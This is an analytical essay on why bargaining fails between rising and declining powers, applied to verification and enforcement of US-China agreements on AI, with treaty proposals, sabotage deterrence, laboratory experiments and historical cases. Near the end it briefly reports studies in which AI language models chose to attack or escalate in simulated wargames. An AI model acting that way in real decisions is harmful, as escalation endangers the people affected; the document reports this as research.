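*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) models hidden information together with a commitment problem caused by shifting power. When hidden information is the only obstacle, fighting should help to end a war, because each side learns from battle what the other can do and their expectations converge. When the model includes both obstacles, resolving the uncertainty can prolong the war instead, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

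A variation on Powell's example shows how this can happen. Suppose fighting is worth 4.8 to B, and B does not know whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.5 next year or to 0.1. Peace can give B at most 6.40 if the fall is small and 3.52 if it is large. B therefore prefers peace as long as it thinks the large fall is less than about 56% likely. If B's initial estimate is 40%, peace can give it up to 5.25 on average. If an early clash shows that A is recovering faster than expected and B's estimate rises to 70%, that figure drops to 4.38. Assuming that fighting is still worth 4.8, the new information leads B to fight on, because B now expects that peace would leave it too weak.

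Wolford and colleagues also find that a state's war aims expand as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong. A state that sabotaged one data centre to gain time might see its rival rebuild quickly and decide that it had to stop the rival's whole programme. If hidden information were the only obstacle, the quick recovery should instead have encouraged the attacker to settle.

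The stronger side can also have a motive to fight. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) models a strong state that fights to crush a weaker one to avoid making concessions later. Both states can expect to do well because they are optimistic about different things. The strong state hopes that its opponent cannot survive the first battle, and the weak state hopes that the strong one lacks the resolve to go on. Each hope rests on private information, but the strong state has a reason to gamble only because it worries about later bargaining.

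Wolford and colleagues conclude that the patterns that a model with only one obstacle predicts should appear only when the other is absent. This is a serious problem for studying the two separately and adding the results. If the United States and China face both obstacles, an inspection could calm or alarm them depending on what it finds.

### What survives of the distinction

Hidden information and unenforceable promises can also occur together without making matters worse. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) examines whether a state that accepts an offer thereby reveals weakness and invites a larger demand. Suppose state B offers 20 to state A, which may be weak or strong, and only a weak A would accept. Once A accepts, B knows that A is weak, and nothing prevents B from breaking the deal to demand more. But 20 is already the least that a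 weak A would take instead of fighting, so B has nothing to gain by doing so.

Fey and colleagues prove that in their model the states behave just as they would if an accepted offer were binding. They contrast this with the model by Wolford and colleagues, in which power itself changes between rounds of bargaining. The lack of an enforcer therefore does not turn every information problem into a commitment problem. It matters when A will be able to get more by force later than it can today, but much less when B has only revised its estimate of A's current strength.

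The distinction is most useful when applied to a particular fear. If China feared a secret American military project that did not exist, evidence that there was no such project could remove the fear. If China feared an open project that it understood correctly and could not deter, it would learn nothing new from another inspection. If it feared what a future president might do, the relevant facts would not exist yet.

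A single measure can address both obstacles. Patell and Guest observe that a signal that conveys information often also changes incentives, because a government that has made its intentions public risks its reputation if it abandons them. But enforcement and information are not interchangeable remedies. If B fears what A will do once A is stronger, a reliable enforcer would remove the danger whether A was open or secretive, restrained or aggressive. Complete information would remove it only if the truth was reassuring, or if B could see the danger in time and credibly threaten to stop it.

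## What verification changes in an AI agreement and what it leaves unsolved

States keep many of their promises because other states would notice a breach and respond, and because they would still need something from those states afterward. Verification only helps others notice the breach. If inspectors report that a state has trained a banned model, their report will not restrain that state unless another government is able and willing to respond.

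### What happens after detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem when governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mainly about how to detect secret ones. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?".

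Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that Iklé distinguished two military responses to cheating. Restorative measures return the two sides to where they would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than that. Iklé thought restoration alone would deter very little, because a state that expects nothing worse has no reason not to cheat.

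Suppose state A would gain 40 from a secret breach, and monitors would catch it 80% of the time. If state B responded to a breach it caught only by restoring the balance, A would still gain 8 on average and could never end up worse off. To deter A, B has to add a penalty of more than 10. With better monitoring that catches 95% of breaches, a penalty of just over 2 is enough.

These figures assume that B always responds to a detected breach. If monitors catch 95% of breaches but B acts on only 30% of those, the penalty has to exceed 100. Perfect monitoring would lower that threshold only to about 93, while always responding to the 95% already caught would lower it to about 2. A government in B's position would gain far more from making its response reliable than from hiring more inspectors.

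Iklé saw several reasons why B might not respond. Its leaders might not want to risk their long-term policies over one breach. They could not count on world opinion, because people forget quickly. Sanctions might work on a cautious state but not on an adventurous one. Punishment would also require B to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. B's threat to punish is therefore also a promise that B may not want to keep when the time comes.

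B may also need to convince others that the breach happened. Roberts writes that many American allies stopped trusting Washington's evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Even governments that accept the evidence may not care enough to act. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A bid for a decisive strategic advantage in AI would threaten every other country, which should make a coalition easier to form. But the coalition would have to act before the bid succeeded.

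### Detecting a breach in time

In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that monitors must be able to detect any militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat the benefit (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller 2020) puts this test more simply, as catching the cheat before it gains a strategic advantage.

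For AI, this means that detecting a breach and responding to it must take less time than the breach needs to produce a lead that nobody can counter. The table applies this rule to four invented cases, counting in months from the start of the breach.

| Time to an unanswerable lead | Time to detect the breach | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 months to spare |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 month too late |
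| 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 months to spare |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 month too late |

If faster AI progress cuts the time needed to gain a lead that others can't counter from 12 months to 8, better monitoring can save the agreement. If that time falls to 4 months, even instant detection is too late, because responding takes 5 months.

Responses to a detected violation can be very slow. Gottemoeller, who helped negotiate the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, says a Russian violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty emerged in 2011. American monitoring of missile tests had worked, but the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. It could wait because one new cruise missile did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A government facing a rapid AI build-up might not have even a year to respond.

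How large a breach must be to matter depends on what the two sides already have. Ford observed in 2009 that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secretly making material for another 30 would not overturn the balance, but in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, the first one would matter immediately. He therefore thought complete disarmament would be extremely hard to verify.

A ban on superintelligence is closer to Ford's disarmed world, because the first system might be decisive. Negotiators can deal with this by setting the limit far below the level they fear, so that a state that breaks it is still far from that level. Ford also reports that James Baker, as secretary of state, wanted verification to reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. In an AI agreement, such a pattern might be a series of training runs, each slightly over the limit.

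### Limits agreed before anyone is far ahead

States can meet the timing rule most easily by limiting development while they are still roughly level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed agreement of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

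Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit.

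The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the limit, but 10,000 would take about 28 hours. Inspectors therefore have some time to find a small hidden cluster, but they have to watch a large data centre almost continuously.

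Officials also have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a state could hide a training run by spreading it across many small sites. Officials could compare owners' declarations with sales records and power use, and take reports from whistleblowers.

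Under New START, each side recorded its missiles' serial numbers, so inspectors arriving at a base knew which ones should be there. Inspectors could similarly check AI chips against a declared list. If 5% of the chips at a large site were undeclared, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling would not help, however, at a site that inspectors did not know existed.

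Inspectors have to work out what the chips are doing at the sites they do know about. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which the owner records every computing job, inspectors rerun some of the jobs in a data centre both sides trust, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip time was too short for a banned run. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and inspectors can explain 90% of their use over 30 days. At the same speed as before, the unexplained tenth is about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, or roughly a quarter of the limit. But if a tenth goes unexplained every month, the unexplained operations would be enough for a banned run in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total, much as Baker wanted for small treaty violations.

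In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of their verification methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often do the same work sooner. Scher and colleagues therefore propose giving inspectors continuing access to the chips at first. This access increases the risk of espionage, which makes states reluctant to accept inspections.

Limits on chips also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of about 4 × 10²² operations could do what once took 10²⁴. Progress can come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

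The draft therefore also bans some research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because developing a new idea does not use much electricity, and interviews with people will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

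Even perfect detection of secret cheating would not stop a member from breaking the agreement openly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If a state expels the inspectors, everyone knows at once, and the outcome depends on whether others can respond before it gains a decisive advantage. The draft lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can go on using current AI, but those chips give a state that breaks the agreement a head start. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

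A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and spend that time surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters under supervision. If it then pursues superintelligence, the others may take "protective actions", which can escalate from sanctions to disrupting its projects. But a state that leaves in order to race will want to keep its chips, so someone has to enforce the withdrawal clause too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite United Nations sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, including remote shut-off devices and moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them.

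They also describe how states might reach such an agreement in six stages:

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and make limited declarations about chips |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them |
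| 4 | Bring the agreement into force |
| 5 | Use the halt to work on safety and on problems such as the concentration of power |
| 6 | Develop superintelligence safely |

This gradual approach lets governments build trust and test their methods before they rely on them. But no cap applies until the fourth stage. A state that pulls ahead during the second or third has less reason to go on to the fourth, and the information it has already shared may show its rival exactly how far behind the rival has fallen. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the gap is still that small, the two countries may have time to finish the sequence.

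The limits might also come too late, because Scher and colleagues designed them to stop dangerous systems from being trained. They write that if there were already a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive monitoring. Given how powerful the leading companies' unreleased models reportedly are, an agreement signed now might need such controls from the start.

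### Warning without limits

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), the AI researcher Mark Daley describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would keep developing AI but declare to each other in advance every training run above an agreed size. They could make these runs as large as they liked, but failing to declare one would break the treaty. Companies and data centres would keep records that were hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

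This directly addresses an information problem, because a government that knows about its rival's next large training run has less reason to assume the worst and can prepare without an emergency programme. Daley thinks both sides might want such a treaty if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if having to react to surprises would hurt them more than secrecy would help them.

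The importance of his condition about monopoly is clearest in a numerical example. Suppose that without a treaty, one of two states, A and B, will surprise the other and gain 20, while the other loses 30 in a rush to catch up. Under the treaty, neither gains nor loses anything. A state will then sign if it thinks its chance of being the one ahead is below 60%. If both agree on the odds, they can make a deal as long as A's chance is between 40% and 60%.

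If the surprise instead brings a lasting monopoly, the winner gains 200 and the loser loses 210. A surprise still wastes 10 overall, but the two states can now make a deal only if A's chance of winning is between about 49% and 51%. Outside that range, the state that expects to be ahead prefers to keep its secrets. Daley likewise concludes that a state that expects to fall behind may welcome warnings, but a leader that expects its advantage to last has no reason to give them.

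Warnings also have to arrive early enough to be useful. Daley notes that if monitors detect a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied, they provide "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and agreed penalties such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. A threshold based on training may also miss some progress, since developers can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

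Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. He expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

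A warning treaty would not slow a power shift. If B learned through the treaty that A was about to start a run that might give A a decisive advantage, B would have no right to ask A to stop. B might speed up its own work or attack. The treaty would therefore be more useful for preventing false alarms than for dealing with a real threat.

### Promises for the time after one side pulls ahead

When one state is already far ahead in AI, its rival may want it to promise, for instance, to share the income from its AI or not to use the AI for coercion. Some of these promises would be easy to verify. An auditor can see within hours that a payment has not arrived, and an ultimatum would be obvious without an inspector.

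Whether the leader keeps its promise depends on whether it would lose anything by breaking it. Suppose A, the leader, has agreed to pay B 50 a year from its AI profits, and B could respond to a missed payment by ending trade worth 60 a year to A. A will keep paying. If AI later lets A make most of what it used to buy from B, the trade might be worth only 30, and A would then gain 20 a year by stopping. Even if B knew A's accounts perfectly and could predict when the payments would end, it could still have no way to change A's mind.

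If A has a decisive strategic advantage, the deadline for any response has already passed under the timing rule. Even perfect monitoring can then record the breach but cannot prevent it.

The leader could instead hand over something it cannot take back. If A promises B access to a model that runs on A's servers, A can end the access at any time. If A gives B a copy of the model, B can keep it. But a copy also gives B some of the power that puts A ahead, so A may refuse. A newer model may also soon make the copy much less useful.

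An agreement is easier to enforce when the leader's advantage is not decisive. The leader may still need foreign chip factories, minerals or customers, and nuclear weapons may still protect its rival's survival. Verification is useful for promises that the rival can enforce with this leverage. The rival can keep its side of the bargain while the leader complies, and withdraw what the leader needs if it does not. Negotiators would therefore do better to tie each promise to something the rival will still be able to withhold than to add inspectors.

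The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would face the same difficulty when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after reducing the danger of concentrated power and setting up a globally monitored development project. Until then, verification can help keep any one state from getting far ahead. Once somebody builds superintelligence, even with everyone's consent, the others will again need a reason to believe that whoever controls it will keep the terms.

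### Sabotage in place of a promise

A state that cannot trust its rival's promises might instead rely on its own ability to stop the rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles if necessary. Because every state would expect this response, none would try.

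The arrangement needs no treaty or enforcer, because each state protects itself. It could also make the response faster. In the last case in the table, a response that took five months was too slow to stop a state that needed only four to finish its project. If B had prepared a cyberattack that took one month, it would have up to three months to detect the project.

Detection remains a problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can observe the other's progress well enough for the threat of sabotage to be stable. The problem is more serious than it was for nuclear deterrence. A state can deter a nuclear attack without foreseeing it, because it can retaliate afterward, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds.

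The essay gives four reasons to doubt that intelligence agencies can reliably track a rival's progress in AI. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. Advances may come in bursts too fast for the agencies to follow. Many companies in many places do the work, with at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying on a rival's progress could also be mistaken for an attempt to steal its technology, and the rival would have reason to spread false information about how far it had got.

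Missing a real bid for dominance or attacking a harmless project could be disastrous. Suppose 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids. If intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects, they will flag 9 real bids and 18 harmless projects. If a state attacked every flagged project, two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones, and one real bid would escape. False alarms also make the threat of attack a weaker deterrent, because a state gains less from restraint if its rival may attack it anyway.

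Verification could prevent many false alarms. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2%, the agencies would flag about 2 harmless projects instead of 18. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that states do not attack data centres that only serve consumers. MAIM reduces the need to trust a future leader's promises but brings back the information problem, because each state has to judge correctly what its rival is building.

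The essay's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials because it needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. This shows that a government can miss an important advance. R1 is weaker evidence that a government would miss a superintelligence project, since R1 did not give China a decisive lead, and a project that could give one might be larger and easier to see. The objection is strongest if a few changes to an algorithm could produce the final leap to superintelligence. The essay does not reject MAIM altogether, and recommends that states watch a wider range of signs and set clear thresholds for action.

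### What governments are discussing now

The talks between the United States and China have so far produced more ways to exchange information than limits on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges before Xi's September visit to Washington candid and constructive. Besides the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, the two countries agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

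These measures are similar in kind to Daley's warning treaty but much weaker. The incident channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong, whereas Daley's treaty would require notice before a large training run began. The second stage of the six-stage plan combines secure channels with yearly disclosures and notice of training runs, but the two governments have announced neither the disclosures nor the notice. Their understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always have a part in military decisions is a promise about conduct. To verify it, each side would have to look inside the other's command systems, which neither is likely to allow.

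*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the Washington summit "short on breakthroughs". Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and if he sees little to gain from an agreement on limits, better verification would not produce one.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

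The second and third aims, transparency and verification, would reduce information problems, but the announcement describes no penalty for a government that breaks its word and no cap on how far a state may advance. The checks would apply to developers, so a government's secret military project might escape them. The first aim comes closest to a limit on development, since governments could decide that companies must not build systems they cannot stop. So far, though, Burnham has presented it only as a principle.

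Independent checks could still help with a later agreement on limits. A government cannot credibly promise to stay below a training threshold if it does not know what its own companies are training. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered to evaluate companies' models and plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopted common standards, they would at least have an agreed way to measure what a future treaty might restrict.

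## Experiments and historical cases that tell the two obstacles apart

A shared way of measuring AI systems would help governments check one another's promises. How much that would help them reach a deal depends on how often bargaining fails because states know too little, and how often because nobody can make a stronger state keep its promises. Researchers cannot settle this from history alone, because governments keep secrets from each other in every real crisis. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the secrets or make promises binding and see what changes.

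### Ten points and a promise to break

In 2011 the political scientist Kai Quek asked 70 Harvard students to play national leaders in a crisis. Quek described the experiment in *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013) and published it in a journal as *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015).

Two students, A and B, started out equally strong and bargained over 10 points. A demanded a number of points, and B could agree or fight. If they fought, each got 5 points but lost 2, leaving 3. If B agreed, they moved to a second stage in which A was stronger. A then made a final demand and B again chose whether to agree or fight, but a fight now left A with 5 points and B with 1.

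In some rounds of Quek's experiment, the computer held A to its first demand, and in others A could change it. Some students knew that fighting would take 2 points from their opponent, while others knew only that it would take between 0 and 4.

With enforcement, A could ask for 7, and B had nothing to gain by fighting because it would get 3 either way. Without enforcement, B could expect A to demand 9 in the second stage, leaving B with 1. B therefore did better by fighting at once for 3, although both players would have preferred an even split.

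| Share of games that ended in war | Opponent's cost known | Opponent's cost hidden | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises enforced | 17% | 23% | 20% |
| Promises not enforced | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| All games | 40% | 39% | |

Enforcement cut the rate of war by about two-thirds. Hiding the opponent's cost made no significant difference.

After five rounds, Quek switched each group of students to the other rule. Among students who had started with the computer enforcing demands, the share of games that ended in war rose from 22% in the fifth round to 67% in the sixth. Among those who had started without enforcement, it fell from 63% to 25%. Each figure comes from fewer than 20 games, but the same students behaved very differently under the two rules, so the overall gap is unlikely to be due to one group being more aggressive.

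The students also fought for the reason the theory gives. When a pair reached the second stage without enforcement, A broke its promise 93% of the time. B often expected this, and 89% of the wars without enforcement began in the first stage, while the two sides were still equal. In five later rounds, Quek let B attack at any time without waiting for a demand. The regression results imply that B chose war in about 73% of those games without enforcement and 8% with it.

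In this experiment, B saw each broken promise as soon as A made its new demand, so it didn't need an inspector. B was free to respond, but by then a fight was worth only 1 point. The students playing B were in much the same position as a government that can detect any breach but has no good way to respond.

### How far the result counts against hidden information

The finding on hidden information is much weaker than the finding on enforcement. If A can break its promise, B should fight regardless of what it knows about A's costs, so hiding those costs should make little difference. The games with enforcement are a fairer test. In those games, the rate of war was 6 percentage points higher when costs were hidden, but there were only 173 of them, and a rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 18.

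The design also left out the opponents most likely to fight, those with low costs. A student who believed that B's cost could be anything from 0 to 4 would do best on average by demanding 6 or 7 points, with a 20% or 40% risk, respectively, that B's cost was low enough to make B refuse. But Quek gave every student a cost of 2. At that cost, B loses nothing by accepting either demand, so the gamble that causes war in models of hidden information was almost always safe in this experiment.

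The experiment hid only costs from the students, so it tested secrecy about something like resolve, but not about military strength or a secret build-up. Every version of the game also included a power shift, so the results are weak evidence about secrecy between rivals whose relative strength is stable. Quek notes that bargaining in economics experiments generally fails more often when one side knows more than the other.

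The subjects were students who played for 50 cents a point and took home about $20 each, so they may not have behaved as national leaders would. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* argues that an experiment with small stakes may understate the commitment problem, because people may trust each other less when lives are at stake. But leaders also have far more to lose by fighting, which could make them more willing to accept a bad peace.

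### How other players avoided the fight

*Preventive Wars* (2022), by Abbink, Dong and Huang, tested this second possibility directly in a larger experiment with 470 students at Nanjing Audit University in China. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20, and fighting cost each side 5. The declining player's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

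Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, but the rising player could hand over at most 10 before the balance changed. It was one token short, for the same reason that Powell's rising state cannot always pay its rival in advance. The players knew all of these numbers. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the game | What the theory predicts | Games in which the declining player fought in the first stage |
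|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift (from a 70% chance of winning) | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | War | 29% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs each side 9 | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 | War | 72% |

A smaller power shift and a binding promise both reduced fighting, as Powell's theory predicts, but by much less than in Quek's experiment. One reason may be that the declining player gave up only one token on average by accepting 10. A cautious player might prefer those 10 tokens to a fight with a one-in-five chance of leaving it 5 tokens poorer. But in Quek's game, player B knew exactly what it would get from each fight.

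Players also fought in many games where a deal should have been possible. Binding promises helped only if they were generous enough, and 42% of the rising players who had to keep their word offered less than the 11 tokens needed. Even when they offered at least 11, 32% of declining players fought. Fairness seems to have mattered. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but many declining players punished anything below 10. They almost always accepted 10, and fighting nearly disappeared in the later rounds. This is the best laboratory support for Fearon's view that nuclear weapons can keep the peace despite a power shift, though losing 9 tokens is far less serious than nuclear war.

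A short conversation halved the rate of fighting, a larger effect than the theory predicts, while the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had no detectable effect. Declining players rejected about two-thirds of first offers of 5 tokens without chat and fewer than a third with it, apparently because many pairs had agreed to split both stages evenly. Some people can therefore build enough trust to rely on a promise that nobody enforces. Whether governments could is less clear, since their leaders change and a decisive lead in AI would be worth much more than the tokens in the experiment.

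Abbink and colleagues also found that the binding promise mainly benefited the declining player, whose average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens. The rising player earned about the same, because it often gave away more than it had to. A state that expects to lead in AI might likewise see little reason to bind itself unless it was confident of getting good terms.

### Why a long future can make things worse

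Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether repeated dealings encourage cooperation, as diplomats often hope. In the Nanjing experiment, playing the same opponent repeatedly reduced fighting. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had pairs bargain while power shifted from one player to the other, with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7 that bargaining would continue into another round. Costly breakdowns were more common when the game was likely to continue, especially once players had gained experience.

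The two results are compatible. In Nanjing, each pair replayed the whole power shift 20 times, so a rising player who behaved well could benefit from its reputation in the next round. In Tingley's game, a longer future mainly meant that the weakened player would suffer from its weakness for longer. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) reached a similar conclusion in a game where the winner of an early conflict gained an advantage later. A race to superintelligence looks more like the last two games, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would not have to face its rival again on equal terms.

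In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when the models could send each other messages, but every game ended in war when they knew it would last exactly ten periods. Each model's payoff was highest when it attacked and the other did nothing, and neither grew stronger over time. The game is therefore closer to Fearon's gunslingers than to a power shift, and it cannot distinguish the two obstacles.

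Results with AI players also depend heavily on the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model escalated far more in simulated crises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and that models were most aggressive when playing the United States. For now, the experiments with people are better evidence about governments.

### Japan after the oil embargo

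Quek also looked for the commitment problem in Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. The United States had imposed a total oil embargo in August, and Japan needed imported oil to keep fighting. Quek read the records of the meetings at which Japan's top leaders debated war and compared what they said before and after the embargo.

At the imperial conference in July, Japan's leaders accepted that their plans might lead to war with the United States and Britain, but they were mainly concerned with China and the Soviet Union. Nobody presented a specific plan to attack the United States. By September, however, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, was warning that supplies were dwindling day by day, and the head of the planning board expected liquid fuel to run out by the following summer. Briefing papers for the September conference predicted that if Japan made concessions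 for a temporary peace, a stronger United States would demand more. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

This is close to the reasoning in Powell's model. The evidence is unusually good, because the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* uses official records of the meetings, and the argument for going to war without delay became prominent only after the embargo. But Quek chose Japan because it faced a sharp power shift, so the case can show how such a shift leads to war, not how often it does. Japan's leaders were also guessing about American aims. If they were wrong to think that concessions would lead to endless demands, the problem was partly one of information, because the United States had no convincing way to show them otherwise.

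The speed of the decline also left little time to negotiate. The September conference agreed to finish preparing for war by late October, and in November the foreign minister said that the deadline left little room for diplomacy. Quek tested the effect of time pressure on the Harvard students by making B's position worsen after either 30 or 60 seconds. In their first attempt, 88% of pairs with the 30-second deadline went to war, compared with 56% of pairs with the 60-second deadline. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Quek used later attempts by one group of students, so this result is only suggestive. If it is right, a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead within months might abandon talks that could have succeeded over several years.

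American export controls on AI chips, like the oil embargo on Japan, reduce what a rival will be able to do later. But the embargo threatened to immobilise a navy that Japan already had, while chip controls mostly slow the growth of AI capabilities that China is still building. China therefore has less reason than Japan had to think that it must act now or lose the chance.

### Wars that outlast ignorance

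Britain's path to war with Germany is harder to classify, though Powell uses it as evidence against explanations based on information alone. British leaders had made concessions partly to find out what would satisfy Hitler. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior Foreign Office official still thought Hitler's ambitions might be limited. In August 1939, days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

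Germany was still uncertain whether Britain would fight. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He spent the next week trying to separate Britain from Poland, and on the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

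Powell concludes that uncertainty about Britain's resolve probably affected when the war came. Hitler would probably not have forced a crisis over Poland in 1939 if he had known Britain would stand firm. But by the summer of 1940 he knew Britain was refusing to settle, and he attacked it for that reason. Hitler had also told his commanders in 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he meant to act by then. Better information might therefore have delayed the war without preventing it.

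This is a good reason to doubt that information problems explain every war, but it does not prove that a commitment problem caused this one. Giving Germany part of Czechoslovakia made it stronger and more able to demand further concessions, which fits the commitment explanation. But Hitler may have wanted more than anyone could accept.

Long civil wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information alone. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 17% lasted three years or more. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 57% lasted at least five years and 32% at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon as observing that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve. If ignorance were the only obstacle, most of these wars should have ended sooner.

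Something else must keep these wars going. One plausible explanation is that nobody can enforce a promise between the two sides, but there are others, such as commanders profiting from the fighting. The argument also applies poorly to AI, where knowledge of a rival goes out of date quickly. Two guerrilla armies may fight in much the same way for a decade, but a government that learned exactly what its rival's best model could do might have to find out again a few months later.

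### Counting past power shifts

Individual cases can show how a power shift leads to war, but measuring how much it raises the risk requires a larger comparison. In the best-known count, the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 episodes in modern history in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Abbink and colleagues report that 12 ended in war.

In a count of 16 historical power shifts, 12 ended in war. That is 75%, but the figure depends on which cases are included. Historians are more likely to remember a rising power as a challenger if a war followed. If another 32 power shifts passed peacefully and attracted little attention, the true rate would be 12 out of 48, or 25%. The count also cannot separate commitment problems from information problems, because a fast-growing country is both hard to trust and hard to assess.

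More careful statistical work has to measure what leaders expected as well as what happened. This is difficult because the danger depends on how much leaders care about the future, and Tingley cites several researchers who could find no reliable way to measure how much they care outside a laboratory.

### What an experiment closer to AI would need

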